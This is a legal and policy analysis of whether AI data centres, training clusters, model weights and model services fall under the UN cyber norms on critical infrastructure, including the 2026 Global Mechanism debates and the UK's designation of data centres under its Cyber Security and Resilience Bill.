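# Whether AI data centres, training clusters and frontier models are critical infrastructure under the UN cyber norms

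## The UN norms on critical infrastructure and the parts of AI infrastructure

The UN cyber norms are eleven voluntary standards for states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's name for computers, networks and what runs on them. A group of government experts wrote them in 2015. Three of the norms concern critical infrastructure, meaning facilities and systems, such as power grids, hospitals and payment networks, whose loss would seriously harm a society's vital functions. Under these three norms, states should not damage such infrastructure by cyber means, should protect their own, and should help other states whose infrastructure is attacked.

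The norms do not list what is critical, and each state decides that for itself. The experts also finished more than seven years before ChatGPT made large AI models widely known to the public, so they were not considering buildings full of AI chips. Whether the norms cover such a building, or the models that companies train and run in it, depends partly on the 2015 wording and partly on what each state has since chosen to treat as critical.

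### Who wrote the norms and what force they have

The norms were written by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the fourth such small group that the UN General Assembly set up to discuss ICTs and international security. Twenty states sent experts, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The group met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and agreed by consensus. Paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists the norms from (a) to (k), and diplomats refer to them by letter. Norm (f) is against damaging critical infrastructure, norm (g) is about protecting it, and norm (h) is about helping others. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States had wanted norms on critical infrastructure and got them.

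The General Assembly's endorsement matters because twenty experts cannot speak for the whole UN membership. Russia introduced the draft resolution in committee on behalf of 25 states, including China and the United States, and dozens more joined as sponsors, including Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015), "welcomes" the experts' report and calls on member states "to be guided" by it when they use ICTs. The Assembly adopted it without a vote as resolution 70/237 on 23 December 2015.

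None of this made the norms law. The experts called them "voluntary, non-binding" and wrote in paragraph 10 that norms are not meant to limit or prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. A state that disregards a norm does not, by that alone, break a legal obligation or owe anyone compensation. The norms give other states a shared standard for judging its conduct. In 2021 a later group of experts described norms and existing law as sitting "alongside each other".

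States still argue over whether that is enough. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, reviewed more than 800 interventions that delegations made on the subject between 2021 and 2025 in the Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), the UN cyber talks open to all states. He found no state that explicitly opposed the norms. But Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua doubted that voluntary norms can keep the peace, and Russia tabled a draft treaty. Cuba and Iran complained that the 2015 process had left out too many states. The United States, Germany, Canada and others answered that the problem is poor compliance, which a treaty would not fix. States are now continuing the debate in the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that succeeded the OEWG in 2026.

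### Norm (f), element by element

Under norm (f), a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" ICT activity that is contrary to its obligations under international law and that does either of two things. One is activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure", and the other is activity that "otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure". The norm then ends with the words "to provide services to the public". Each of these conditions narrows the norm, some of them considerably.

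The norm addresses states, and it concerns criminals and companies only when a state supports them. Weaver (2020) wrote the commentary *Submission of Australia’s independent expert* as a member of the group that produced the 2021 guidance. She explained that the words "knowingly support" prevent a state from evading the norm by using proxies. A separate norm, norm (c), covers a state that supports nobody but knowingly lets others launch wrongful cyber acts from its territory.

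The harm must be done through ICT activity, such as malware that wipes servers or shuts down a cooling system. A missile or drone strike would not qualify even if it did the same damage, though other law may well forbid it.

The activity must also breach an obligation that the state already has. Weaver reads this strictly, as requiring an act that international law attributes to the state and that violates a treaty or a rule of customary law. International law attributes to a state the acts of its own organs, of people who exercise governmental authority, and of people who work under its direction or control. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with "knowingly support", because a state can support a hacking group with money or tools without directing it. If Weaver is right, the support itself would presumably have to breach one of the state's obligations.

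The legal condition is the biggest limit on norm (f). The norm does not cover an operation that breaks no rule of international law, however much it destroys, and states disagree about which peacetime cyber operations break one. Although the norm covers only what the law already forbids, it singles out one class of unlawful act as especially serious and gives other states agreed language for objecting. This is less than a ban on attacking critical infrastructure, but short versions of the norm tend to leave out the legal condition. The experts dropped it from the summary at the head of their own report, along with the closing words about services to the public, and the Council on Foreign Relations also left out both.

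The activity must damage critical infrastructure or impair its use and operation. The experts did not define either verb. Damage plainly includes wrecked equipment and may include erased data. Impairment would cover systems that an attacker has locked, slowed or switched off. Ordinary espionage falls outside the norm because copying data neither damages infrastructure nor impairs its use.

It is unclear whether "intentionally", which comes directly before "damages", also applies to "impairs". The UN's French translation of the summary applies it only to damage. The Council on Foreign Relations paraphrased the norm as covering activity that "intentionally damages or impairs", which seems to apply it to both. The difference would matter if malware spread beyond its target and accidentally disabled a hospital network. Under the French wording, this could count as impairment if it also breached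 an international obligation.

The 2021 experts described critical infrastructure as "the backbone of a society's vital functions, services and activities". Their examples of sectors that serve the public include commercial and financial services and telecommunications, which private companies run in many countries, so "services to the public" cannot mean only state services. They also mentioned infrastructure that serves several states, so the public served need not be in the country where the infrastructure is located.

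### Do the last words limit both halves?

The phrase "to provide services to the public" may qualify both parts of the norm, damage and impairment, or only impairment. Suppose a state treats a government research supercomputer as critical, although it has no outside users, and another state's hackers destroy it. If the phrase qualifies both parts, the norm does not apply, because the computer did not serve the public. If it qualifies only impairment, the norm covers the destruction but would not cover knocking the computer offline for a week.

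The second reading, on which only impairment has to involve a public service, fits the grammar better. The phrase directly follows "use and operation" and describes what the infrastructure is used for. The drafters also wrote "critical infrastructure" twice, once for each verb, though one mention would have been enough if everything after it applied to both.

The word "otherwise" supports the opposite reading. If activity damages infrastructure "or otherwise impairs" its use, then damage is one way of impairing that use, and in both cases what is impaired is the provision of services to the public. The norm's purpose also fits this reading. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which contains the later guidance on all eleven norms, explains norm (f) by the "elevated risk of harm to the population" that such activity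 brings.

The same guidance gives some support to both readings. In paragraph 45, the experts introduced their list as examples of critical infrastructure sectors "that provide essential services to the public", which suggests that critical infrastructure usually provides such services. But in paragraph 46 they asked states to review cyber activities that may affect another state's critical infrastructure "or the delivery of essential public services" there, which treats the two as separate things. The first OEWG's 2021 report repeated the norm almost word for word, including the ambiguity. The grammar seems to slightly favour the reading in which the reference to public services limits only impairment, but a government could reasonably defend the other reading.

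### Norms (g) and (h)

Under norm (g), each state should take "appropriate measures" to protect its own critical infrastructure from ICT threats. The norm lacks norm (f)'s legal condition and its phrase about services to the public, and it covers threats from criminals as well as states. For guidance on what counts as appropriate, the experts pointed to UN General Assembly resolution 58/199, *Creation of a global culture of cybersecurity* (2004). Its annex has eleven elements, including emergency warning networks, a study of how infrastructures depend on one another, communications that work in a crisis, exercises, and laws and trained staff for prosecuting attackers. The 2021 experts added that states hosting infrastructure on which other countries rely could encourage cross-border cooperation with its owners and operators to improve its security.

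Under norm (h), a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious cyber attack may ask another state for help, and may ask the state from whose territory the attack comes to act against it. A state that receives either request should respond if the request is "appropriate", with due regard for sovereignty. Under the 2021 guidance, it should offer help that is within its capacity and resources and practicable in the circumstances, but it does not have to guarantee a result. It may bring in private companies to help.

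A request under norm (h) goes more smoothly if the requesting state has already decided what it considers critical. *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure* (2021), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends that states prepare domestically before any incident, including by designating critical sectors and maintaining a list of critical assets.

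### How each state came to decide what is critical

The rule that states decide for themselves which infrastructure is critical is older than the norms. It began in the preamble of resolution 58/199, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 23 December 2003. The preamble says that "each country will determine its own critical information infrastructures", meaning the systems that connect power generation, transport, banking, water supply and similar services and affect how they run. The resolution was about countries protecting their own systems, a matter in which others have little reason to have a say. The Assembly repeated the line in a resolution of December 2009, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, and attached a voluntary questionnaire that governments could use to review their own efforts.

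The 2015 experts included the rule indirectly rather than writing it into norm (f). Under norm (g), states should take into account resolution 58/199, which contains the rule. Elsewhere in their report, the experts suggested that states voluntarily tell one another which categories of infrastructure they consider critical, to build confidence.

According to the United Nations, the next group of experts, which met in 2016 and 2017, reached no consensus on a final report, so there was no agreed commentary on the norms until 2021. In the meantime, Weaver set out the case for letting each state decide which infrastructure is critical. States have different priorities and ways of categorising infrastructure, she wrote, and what is critical for one may not be critical for another. She also reported that some states hesitate to name particular sectors, in case they seem to condone attacks on the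 sectors they leave out.

The guidance that experts from 25 states agreed in May 2021 repeats much of this in very similar words. Under paragraph 44, each state determines "which infrastructures or sectors it deems critical within its jurisdiction", following its own priorities and methods. In paragraph 45, the experts added that their examples neither stop a state from designating other infrastructure nor condone attacks on categories they had not named. Under paragraph 48, which concerns norm (g), each state also chooses its own protective measures, and the experts wrote that formally designating infrastructure as critical "can be helpful" for protecting it.

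Between 2003 and 2021, the rule expanded from information infrastructure to infrastructure of every kind. Because paragraph 44 is part of the guidance on norm (f), one state's view of its own infrastructure now affects what all other states should refrain from doing. The words "within its jurisdiction" give the choice to the state that hosts the facility, not to the home country of the company that owns it or the countries where its users live.

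The guidance does not require formal designation for norm (f) to apply. A state "deems" infrastructure critical, and it could do that without a statute or a published list. But other states would then have trouble knowing which infrastructure the norm protects.

### The parts of AI infrastructure

"AI infrastructure" is too broad a term to test against norm (f), because it covers some things that serve the public and others that do not. Most of the differences come from two kinds of computing work, training and inference. In training, a company uses many specialised chips, often for weeks or months, to produce a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model responds to users. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer requests. An outage during inference hurts users immediately, while an outage during training mostly delays a model that is not yet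 finished.

| Object | What it is | Does it serve the public directly? |
|---|---|---|
| General data centre | A building or campus of computers for storage and processing, with its power, cooling and network links | It depends on the tenants: yes if they run payments or patient records there, no if they keep only internal archives |
| Cloud region selling inference | A group of data centres in one area that a provider offers as a single location, where customers can run finished models | Yes, often through the customers' own websites and apps |
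| Training cluster | A large group of linked AI chips used to create a model | No |
| Model weights | The file of numbers that makes up a trained model | No, until someone loads it onto chips and runs it |
| Model service | The working product, such as a chat app or a connection for other software, through which people send requests to a model | Yes |

A model service is easy to confuse with the cloud region it runs in. The region is a place under the jurisdiction of one state, which can deem it critical under paragraph 44. The service may run in regions in different countries at once. If one region fails, the company may be able to send requests to another, and users might notice only slower answers. But an attack on the service's own software or login system could cut off users everywhere without damaging any building.

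Whether norm (f) covers an operation against a training cluster depends largely on the norm's closing words, "to provide services to the public". Suppose the host state deems the cluster critical and a cyber operation against it breaches international law. If the closing words limit only impairment, the norm covers an operation that intentionally burns out the chips, but not one that slows the work or spoils the results without damaging anything. If they limit damage as well, the norm covers neither operation. The host state could reply that the cluster will serve the public later, through the model it produces. That stretches the text, which refers to the use and operation of infrastructure to provide services and does not mention future services. The reply is stronger where the company also uses some of the same chips for inference, since part of the cluster then already serves users.

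Model weights are the hardest part to fit under the norm. A thief who copies them leaves the original file unchanged, so the theft neither damages nor impairs anything, however much it harms the owner. Deleting one copy does little damage if the company keeps others. But an intruder who alters the weights that a model service is running can change the answers it gives every user, and that looks much more like impairing a service to the public than tampering with a file.

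## Data centres and AI in UN reports and debates, 2021 to 2026

A government that has never announced which of its facilities are critical might still want to invoke norm (f) after another state's hackers wreck a data centre on its territory, and it would look for support in UN texts. Two UN groups gave examples of critical infrastructure in 2021, but neither list includes data centres or AI. Data centres and AI both came up in 2025, when states agreed a longer survey of cyber threats, and in July 2026, when governments debated the subject at the Global Mechanism's first substantive session, though seldom as things that norm (f) covers.

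### The example lists of 2021

Paragraph 45 of the 2021 expert guidance lists critical infrastructure sectors, starting with health care because of the Covid-19 pandemic, followed by energy, power generation, water and sanitation, education, commercial and financial services, transport, telecommunications and electoral processes. It also includes infrastructure that serves more than one state, for example the internet's own technical infrastructure, where this is essential to the network's general availability or integrity. The first OEWG's 2021 report has a shorter list in paragraph 18, naming only medical facilities, financial services, energy, water, transport and sanitation. In the next sentence, the OEWG expressed concern about attacks on critical infrastructure that affect elections, public institutions or the internet's general availability or integrity.

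Apart from medical facilities, the items on these lists are sectors and services rather than kinds of building. A data centre can therefore be covered because of the work it does for its tenants, such as processing a bank's payments or storing a hospital's patient records. This is probably the easiest way to bring a general data centre or cloud region under norm (f), and it does not depend on whether data centres as a class are critical infrastructure. The same reasoning does not cover a training cluster, because its chips do no work for the bank or the hospital.

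The experts listed "commercial and financial services" among the sectors that provide essential services to the public. This entry looks more promising for AI companies, since selling access to a model is plainly a commercial service, but if every commercial service qualified, the norm would also protect online games and clothes shops. An AI company would have to show that the public could not easily do without its product, which is easier for a model that sorts emergency calls than for one that drafts personal messages.

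The experts did not mean their examples to be exhaustive, so the absence of data centres from the list is no argument for or against counting them as critical infrastructure. The experts also refused to condone attacks on unlisted categories, but this is weaker than stating that norm (f) covers those categories.

### What states agreed in 2025

The second OEWG adopted its last report, the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (United Nations, 2025), by consensus on 11 July 2025. In paragraph 20, states expressed concern that data centres and cloud computing services are "increasingly vulnerable to malicious ICT activity which may have widespread consequences". They expressed the same concern about other technologies and services, including industrial control systems, 5G networks, internet-connected devices, firewalls, routers and the companies that run computer systems for other organisations.

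Paragraph 26 is about new technologies. Its points on AI are mostly about misuse: language models have made it easier for people to launch cyber attacks, and AI can generate malware and deepfakes. But states also underscored the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure. They did not mention chips, training clusters or weights. The weights of a running model are presumably part of an "AI system", but it is less clear whether a stored copy is.

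Both paragraphs are in the chapter on threats. In the chapter on norms, states repeated norms (f), (g) and (h) and called for stronger protection of all critical infrastructure, but gave no examples of sectors or facilities. The placement alone does not show that states meant to keep data centres and AI out of the norms, since the first OEWG's list of critical sectors was also in a chapter on threats.

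The wording is better evidence. In 2021, states wrote that critical infrastructure "may include" the sectors they named, whereas in paragraph 20 they wrote only that certain technologies are vulnerable. Those technologies include every office firewall and internet-connected doorbell, so states cannot have meant that everything in the paragraph is critical infrastructure.

| Passage | Chapter | What it names | Does it call these things critical infrastructure? |
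|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 expert guidance, paragraph 45 | Norms | Nine or so sectors, and the internet's essential technical infrastructure | Yes, as examples |
| First OEWG report (2021), paragraph 18 | Threats | Medical facilities, financial services, energy, water, transport, sanitation | Yes, as examples |
| Second OEWG report (2025), paragraph 19 | Threats | Undersea cables and orbital communication networks | Not expressly, but it links them to the internet's essential technical infrastructure |
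| Second OEWG report (2025), paragraph 20 | Threats | Data centres, cloud services and other vulnerable technologies | No |
| Second OEWG report (2025), paragraph 26 | Threats | AI systems and training data | No |

Paragraph 20 may still help a government that decides to treat its data centres as critical, a choice that paragraph 17 again leaves to each state. If other governments call the designation eccentric or self-serving, the host state can reply that they all agreed in 2025 that attacks on data centres may have widespread consequences. They would still not have to accept the designation, but it would be harder for them to dismiss.

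A data centre also has some protection whether or not it is critical. In the chapter on international law, states reaffirmed that they have jurisdiction over the ICT infrastructure on their territory. They added that cyber operations short of a use of force may still breach other rules, such as sovereignty or the ban on intervention in a state's affairs. Norm (f) adds further protection only if the data centre is critical.

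### Who spoke about data centres in July 2026

The Global Mechanism met in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and Switzerland spoke about data centres on the first afternoon. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, Switzerland was concerned about a heightened threat to the technical infrastructure essential to the internet's general availability and integrity. It said that this infrastructure included submarine cables, orbital communication networks and data centres.

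In 2025, states had linked cables and orbital networks to the internet in paragraph 19, and had listed data centres in the next paragraph with firewalls and routers. Switzerland grouped cables, orbital networks and data centres together. The grouping matters because the 2021 experts gave the internet's essential technical infrastructure as an example of infrastructure that can be critical. If data centres are part of it, a government could invoke a UN text on their behalf without first designating them as critical.

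It is less clear how many other states share this view. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, cites Switzerland, Bangladesh, Ghana and the Pacific Islands Forum for concerns about subsea cables, orbital infrastructure and data centres. But Bangladesh and the Forum spoke about cables, not data centres. Bangladesh, whose connection to the world depends on a few landing stations, wanted confidence-building measures to protect them. In the part of its statement that it gave on the afternoon of 21 July, Ghana recalled the damage to a submarine cable in 2024 and called such infrastructure a strategic national asset. It also said it had identified 13 sectors of critical information infrastructure under its own law, according to the UN transcript of that meeting.

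Iran went further than Switzerland on the morning of 21 July, when it accused the United States and Israel of coordinated cyber and physical attacks on its "critical ICT infrastructure". According to the United Nations transcript, Iran included data centres, "artificial intelligence infrastructure", telecommunications facilities and electronics factories in this category. Iran was directly claiming that AI facilities are critical, but it did so while accusing its enemies and did not explain which facilities it meant or what they did for the public. Israel replied that its operations had complied with international law, and the United States criticised the Iranian government, but neither discussed whether AI infrastructure can be critical.

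Several African states were more concerned about the cloud. Nigeria and Malawi both listed attacks on cloud infrastructure or services among the threats. Botswana warned that one configuration mistake or targeted attack at a major provider could cut people off from essential public services. This supports protecting cloud regions because of the services that depend on them, the same argument as for the bank's payments.

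In its national statement, the United States said that states should not conduct or knowingly support malicious cyber activity against critical infrastructure. This wording shortens norm (f) and again omits the condition that the activity breaches international law. The United States did not mention data centres or AI. China warned that AI was exposing critical infrastructure to greater risk, but did not name data centres as part of that infrastructure.

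Russia, which also did not name data centres, complained that large technology companies, including AI developers, present themselves as neutral while they work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a related point out of concern for civilians. It said that technology companies provide infrastructure both to the public and to parties to armed conflicts, which exposes the infrastructure to real risks. Russia did not argue that such companies' facilities lose their protection, but a government could start from the same complaint to deny that a particular data centre serves the public. Norm (f) does not require a facility to serve only the public, so having military customers would not by itself take a facility outside the norm.

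### Which AI facilities the internet depends on

The Swiss argument works only for facilities that the internet needs to function generally. One way to test whether a facility qualifies is to imagine that it fails and consider what would still work.

Some data centres are clearly essential to the internet because of the network equipment in them. Many of the exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another are in commercial data centres, and if a large exchange point fails, connections between many networks may slow down or break. Other data centres house servers for the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. If such a data centre also houses AI chips, an attack on the shared power supply or cooling may well harm the internet, but an attack on the chips alone would not.

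A cloud region that sells inference is a harder case. If it fails, its customers' websites and apps, perhaps thousands of them, may go down, but traffic still flows between other networks and sites hosted elsewhere still load. The region comes closer to passing if its owner also uses it to run domain name servers or deliver a large share of the web's content.

If a training cluster fails, the internet keeps working, because the cluster's chips exchange data mainly with one another, over links inside the campus. A model service does not meet the test either, because it relies on the internet, which can run without it. This could change if network operators came to rely on a model to route traffic or block attacks and could not quickly go back to older tools.

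The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of former officials and experts, made a similar distinction when it defined the "public core" of the internet. In 2017 it proposed that neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the general availability or integrity of this core. The definition covers the routing and forwarding of data packets, the systems of names and numbers, the cryptographic mechanisms for security and identity, and the physical media that carry traffic. The explanation of physical media lists data centres, together with cable landing stations, as facilities that support cables. The commission left out cable systems that serve only the customers of individual companies, and it did not include computing power or storage as such.

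The commission's definition does not determine what the UN texts mean, and Switzerland did not say that it meant only data centres of this kind. The UN experts did not define the internet's "general availability", and most people would regard losing access to their bank, messages and news as an internet failure, even if the network still carried traffic. On this wider reading, the largest cloud regions might qualify, but so could almost any large host of popular websites, and the word "essential" would then exclude very little. The narrower reading seems better, and it leaves out most AI facilities. Even the wider reading does not cover a cluster that only trains models.

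### AI as a target, and the argument over new norms

In July 2026 most states that spoke about AI treated it as something attackers use, and a few also treated it as a possible target. Singapore told the plenary that states need to prepare for AI as a threat, work with it as a tool and "defend AI as a target". Colombia called for effective measures to protect AI systems from attack. Estonia mentioned the manipulation of AI systems and their poisoning, which means tampering with the data that a model learns from.

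Mexico gave the fullest reason, according to the United Nations transcript. It was concerned about the security of models, the integrity of their data and their supply chain because AI is becoming "a cross-cutting layer on which critical infrastructure depends". On this view, a model that helps to run a power grid matters because of the grid. The norms could therefore cover the inference service that runs the model, since disabling it might impair the grid's service to the public. The argument does not make every model critical, and even this one may not be critical if the operator can run the grid by hand or switch to another model.

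Switzerland saw no need for new voluntary norms on AI. It argued that the existing norms are not specific to any technology and are generally broad enough for the problems AI poses in cybersecurity. If so, an AI data centre could qualify as critical infrastructure, but only under the same conditions as a water plant or a telephone exchange. The next day, Brazil said that the norms had lasted well because they focus on actions rather than specific technologies, but it was willing to discuss new ones if there was consensus.

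Many other states wanted to put the existing norms into practice first. The Pacific Islands Forum, South Korea and Israel took this position on 21 July. The United States said states should not be "searching for gaps that do not exist". By contrast, Iran wanted a structured process for writing additional norms, and a speaker identified in the UN transcript as Bangladesh, but apparently from Morocco, said the list should be able to change with technologies such as AI.

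China made the most detailed proposal, which called for new norms on data security, critical infrastructure, supply chains and AI's effects on cybersecurity. The AI norm would guard against the risks that frontier models create, but would not protect the models from attack. Türkiye suggested voluntary norms for developing and deploying advanced models, with a similar purpose. A new AI norm along these lines might therefore not help an AI company whose data centre another state had sabotaged.

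China's version of the norm on critical infrastructure would affect such a company more. China said states should not use cyber means to damage other countries' critical infrastructure, especially in areas such as energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government. It left the list open but did not name data centres or AI. Its statement did not repeat norm (f)'s condition that the activity breach international law. The transcript is garbled at this point, but China's version also appears to forbid the theft of key data from critical infrastructure, which norm (f) does not cover. If a host state treated an AI company's systems as critical, China's version might therefore apply to a spy who copied the weights without damaging anything.

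### The thematic groups of December 2026

The Global Mechanism has left more detailed discussion to two thematic groups, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. UNIDIR gives the first group's topic as "Emerging ICT threats and impacts of technological developments affecting critical infrastructure". Australia and Egypt co-facilitate this group. The second group, under Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the basic capacities states need to protect critical infrastructure and carry out what they have agreed.

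The first topic seems to be mainly about how new technology affects critical infrastructure from outside. AI-assisted hacking fits easily under it. Delegations could also discuss whether an AI data centre is itself critical infrastructure, but one of them would probably have to raise the question. South Africa had asked the group to discuss norms (f), (g) and (h), and Malawi agreed that they needed close attention.

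Such a discussion could not produce a binding answer. The group meets informally, and its recommendations have to go to the plenary, where states decide by consensus. In July states were still arguing about how to choose the topic. China objected to the chair selecting whichever topic appeared to have the most support, saying that this would turn consensus into a kind of vote.

States do not need a new norm, or even a joint recommendation, to say how they understand the existing ones. According to the United Nations transcript, Tonga, which lost its only international cable in a volcanic eruption in 2022, told the plenary that the existing norms squarely address the sabotage of submarine cables. In the same transcript, Vanuatu asked other states to affirm, in their conduct and in their statements to the Global Mechanism, that the norms protect systems for disaster warning and relief. A government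 could ask for the same affirmation about data centres that run public services, and the replies would show how widely other states accept that the norms protect them. In the July debate on threats, the states that spoke of AI as a target wanted a better understanding of the risks, good practice and protective measures, but did not ask for such an affirmation.

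## The UK's 2024 listing of data centres and the duties that follow

On 12 September 2024 the UK government announced that it now classed data centres as critical national infrastructure (CNI), the British term for critical infrastructure. The 2021 UN guidance lets each state decide what counts as critical infrastructure. Because the listing covers data centres themselves, the UK does not have to argue case by case that a hospital or a bank depends on a particular building. But the listing created no duties for data centre operators, and more than two years later Parliament is still working on the law that will impose them.

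### What the government listed, and why

Data centres were the first addition to the UK's list of critical national infrastructure (CNI) since space and defence in 2015, according to the government's press release, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*. In a note to editors, the government said CNI would include both the buildings and the cloud operators, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that use them to supply ordinary services like iCloud. It set no minimum size and did not distinguish between kinds of computing.

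The government wanted to protect data already held in data centres, including NHS patient records, financial information and smartphone photos, from cyber attacks, outages and bad weather. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, also mentioned the CrowdStrike incident of that summer, which disrupted software for appointments, prescriptions and health records at 60% of GP practices. This was an odd example, because a faulty update to security software had crashed computers around the world, and nobody had attacked a data centre.

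Neither Kyle nor the industry figures quoted in the press release mentioned AI. The opposition spokesman did so later, telling a Commons committee in February 2026 that data centres were critical to the UK's ambition to become "an AI superpower", because companies need secure computing capacity to train models (Westminster Brief's transcript, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026). But the government kept to its original reasons, pointing again to patient records and financial systems when the Lords first debated the bill in July 2026, according to Westminster Brief.

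Under the new status, the government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, give operators priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and coordinate the emergency services in a crisis. If an attack hit a data centre holding critical NHS data, the government would intervene to limit the effect on appointments and operations. It also expected the listing to deter cyber criminals, though it announced no new offence or punishment.

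### A training cluster under the British definition

The National Protective Security Authority, which advises the government and businesses on physical and personnel security, publishes the official definition of critical national infrastructure (CNI). It covers assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, and the essential workers who run them, if their loss or compromise could have a major detrimental effect on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, taking into account significant economic or social impacts. It also covers them if their loss or compromise could significantly affect national security, national defence or the functioning of the state.

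If a company loses a training cluster to a cyber attack, its next model may be months late and it may lose a lot of money, but hospitals, banks and power stations carry on. Under the definition, economic impact matters in judging how badly an essential service suffers, so a large private loss would probably not be enough by itself to make the cluster critical. The case is stronger if the company was training a model for an essential service. The definition covers the integrity of services as well as their availability, and an intruder who tampered with the training data might cause a hospital's model to give bad advice. The hospital could still catch the problem before using the model.

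A training cluster can more easily meet the national security part of the definition, because that part does not require an essential service. If the armed forces were counting on a model, losing the cluster training it could affect national defence. Theft of the model's weights could also do so, since theft is a form of compromise.

The British definition is wider than norm (f) because it includes facilities that matter only to the security of the state and takes account of stolen information. The UK could reasonably treat a training cluster as CNI and still have no grounds under norm (f) to object if a foreign spy copied the weights.

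The Authority also advises that not everything in a national infrastructure sector is critical. The 2024 announcement listed data centres as a class, but it did not establish that every data centre meets the definition.

### The law behind the listing

The listing was an administrative act that a minister could announce without a vote in Parliament. In *Data centres*, a factsheet on the planned law updated in March 2026, the UK government acknowledged that the sector still had "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience". The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, the UK's general rules on cyber security for essential services, already covered cloud computing, but they did not cover a company that only owned the building and rented out space in it.

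The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close this gap by amending the 2018 regulations so that larger data centres count as an essential service. The law firm Gowling WLG says the Bill gives the designation practical effect.

The government introduced the Bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In early December 2026 the Bill was therefore close to becoming law, but its text could still change.

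After the Bill passes, ministers will still have to bring the duties into force through secondary legislation, which will also set many of the details, such as what makes an incident significant. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, implementation was already planned to run into 2029 before a reorganisation of government departments raised the possibility of delay.

Whether the Bill covers a data centre depends mainly on its size. The factsheet gives a threshold of 1 megawatt of rated IT load, which is the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation. The threshold is 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data centre, which its owner runs solely for its own IT needs. Both thresholds were still in the Bill in August 2026, when Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, proposed adding another test.

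### A 100-megawatt campus that only trains models

A 100-megawatt campus in England, used only to train its owner's models, would be large by British standards. It would add about a twentieth to the UK's data centre capacity, which *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), puts at about 2 gigawatts.

The campus fits the factsheet's definition of a data centre because it has halls for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, with their own power supply, cooling and security. The definition does not depend on what the chips compute. Because the owner has no outside customers, the 10-megawatt threshold applies, and the campus is far above it. Even if the 100-megawatt figure included cooling and other overheads, and these took a third of the power, the IT load would still be about 67 megawatts.

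Foreign ownership would not exempt the company from the duties. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the Bill, told the Commons committee that it covers organisations established abroad if they provide essential services in the UK. The national security exemption covers services that the intelligence agencies provide and those that handle secret or top secret data for the government, so an ordinary commercial campus would not qualify. The campus would therefore be subject to the duties once they are in force.

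The answer would be less certain if the campus consisted of many small buildings. The factsheet defines the service as providing "a physical structure", so an owner with a dozen 8-megawatt buildings might argue that each one is a separate data centre below the threshold. Ofcom, the communications regulator that will oversee the sector, would presumably resist that argument.

| Facility in the UK | Threshold | Inside the regime? |
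|---|---|---|
| 100 MW campus where the owner trains its own models | 10 MW | Yes |
| 6 MW cluster where the owner trains its own models | 10 MW | No |
| 6 MW cluster in a data centre that rents space to AI companies | 1 MW | Yes |
| 2 MW data centre that rents space to banks | 1 MW | Yes |
| Data centre of any size that handles top secret data for the government | Exempt | No |

The two 6-megawatt clusters could contain identical chips and train identical models, but one company owns its building and the other is a tenant. The last row also shows that a cluster outside the regime can still be important, since a government cluster for classified work could easily meet the national security part of the CNI definition.

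Once the duties applied to the 100-megawatt campus, other states could hardly doubt that the UK considered it critical. The campus would also count as an essential service under British law, but one country's statute does not change what "services to the public" means in norm (f). Other states could also dispute whether an operation against the campus broke international law, and the UK's narrow view of sovereignty in cyberspace would not help its case.

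### What protecting the campus would involve

The British regime shows in some detail what "appropriate measures" under norm (g) can be, and its central duty uses almost the same words. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" technical and organisational measures to manage risks to the systems their service relies on, and to prevent incidents or limit their effects so that the service continues. The owner of the training campus might keep the cooling plant's controls off the office network, test the backup power and practise restoring a training run from saved copies.

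The owner would also have to register with Ofcom within three months of becoming an operator of an essential service, giving its name, address, contact details and representatives. It would have to report significant changes later. Registration matters because a regulator cannot warn or inspect a company it does not know about, and until now the government has had no complete register of the sites it calls critical.

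If the owner then found an intruder in the cooling controls, it would have 24 hours from becoming aware of a reportable incident to send Ofcom a first notice and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The NCSC would receive both, as Business Quarter explained, and could check whether the same intruder was inside other data centres. The owner might have to report the intrusion even if no chip had stopped working, because the government wants reports of incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Her amendment would have limited reports to incidents with an actual or likely impact.

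Data centre operators must also notify customers whom an incident has probably harmed, so that those customers can protect themselves. This matters a great deal when the customer is a hospital. The training campus has no customers, so its operator would have no one to notify under this duty.

It is harder to tell whether the owner would have to report stolen weights. The 2018 regulations treat the confidentiality of stored data as part of a system's security, which suggests that the owner would. But the reporting duty in the factsheet concerns systems "relied on to provide that data centre service". Those clearly include the power and cooling controls, and may or may not include the servers that store the weights.

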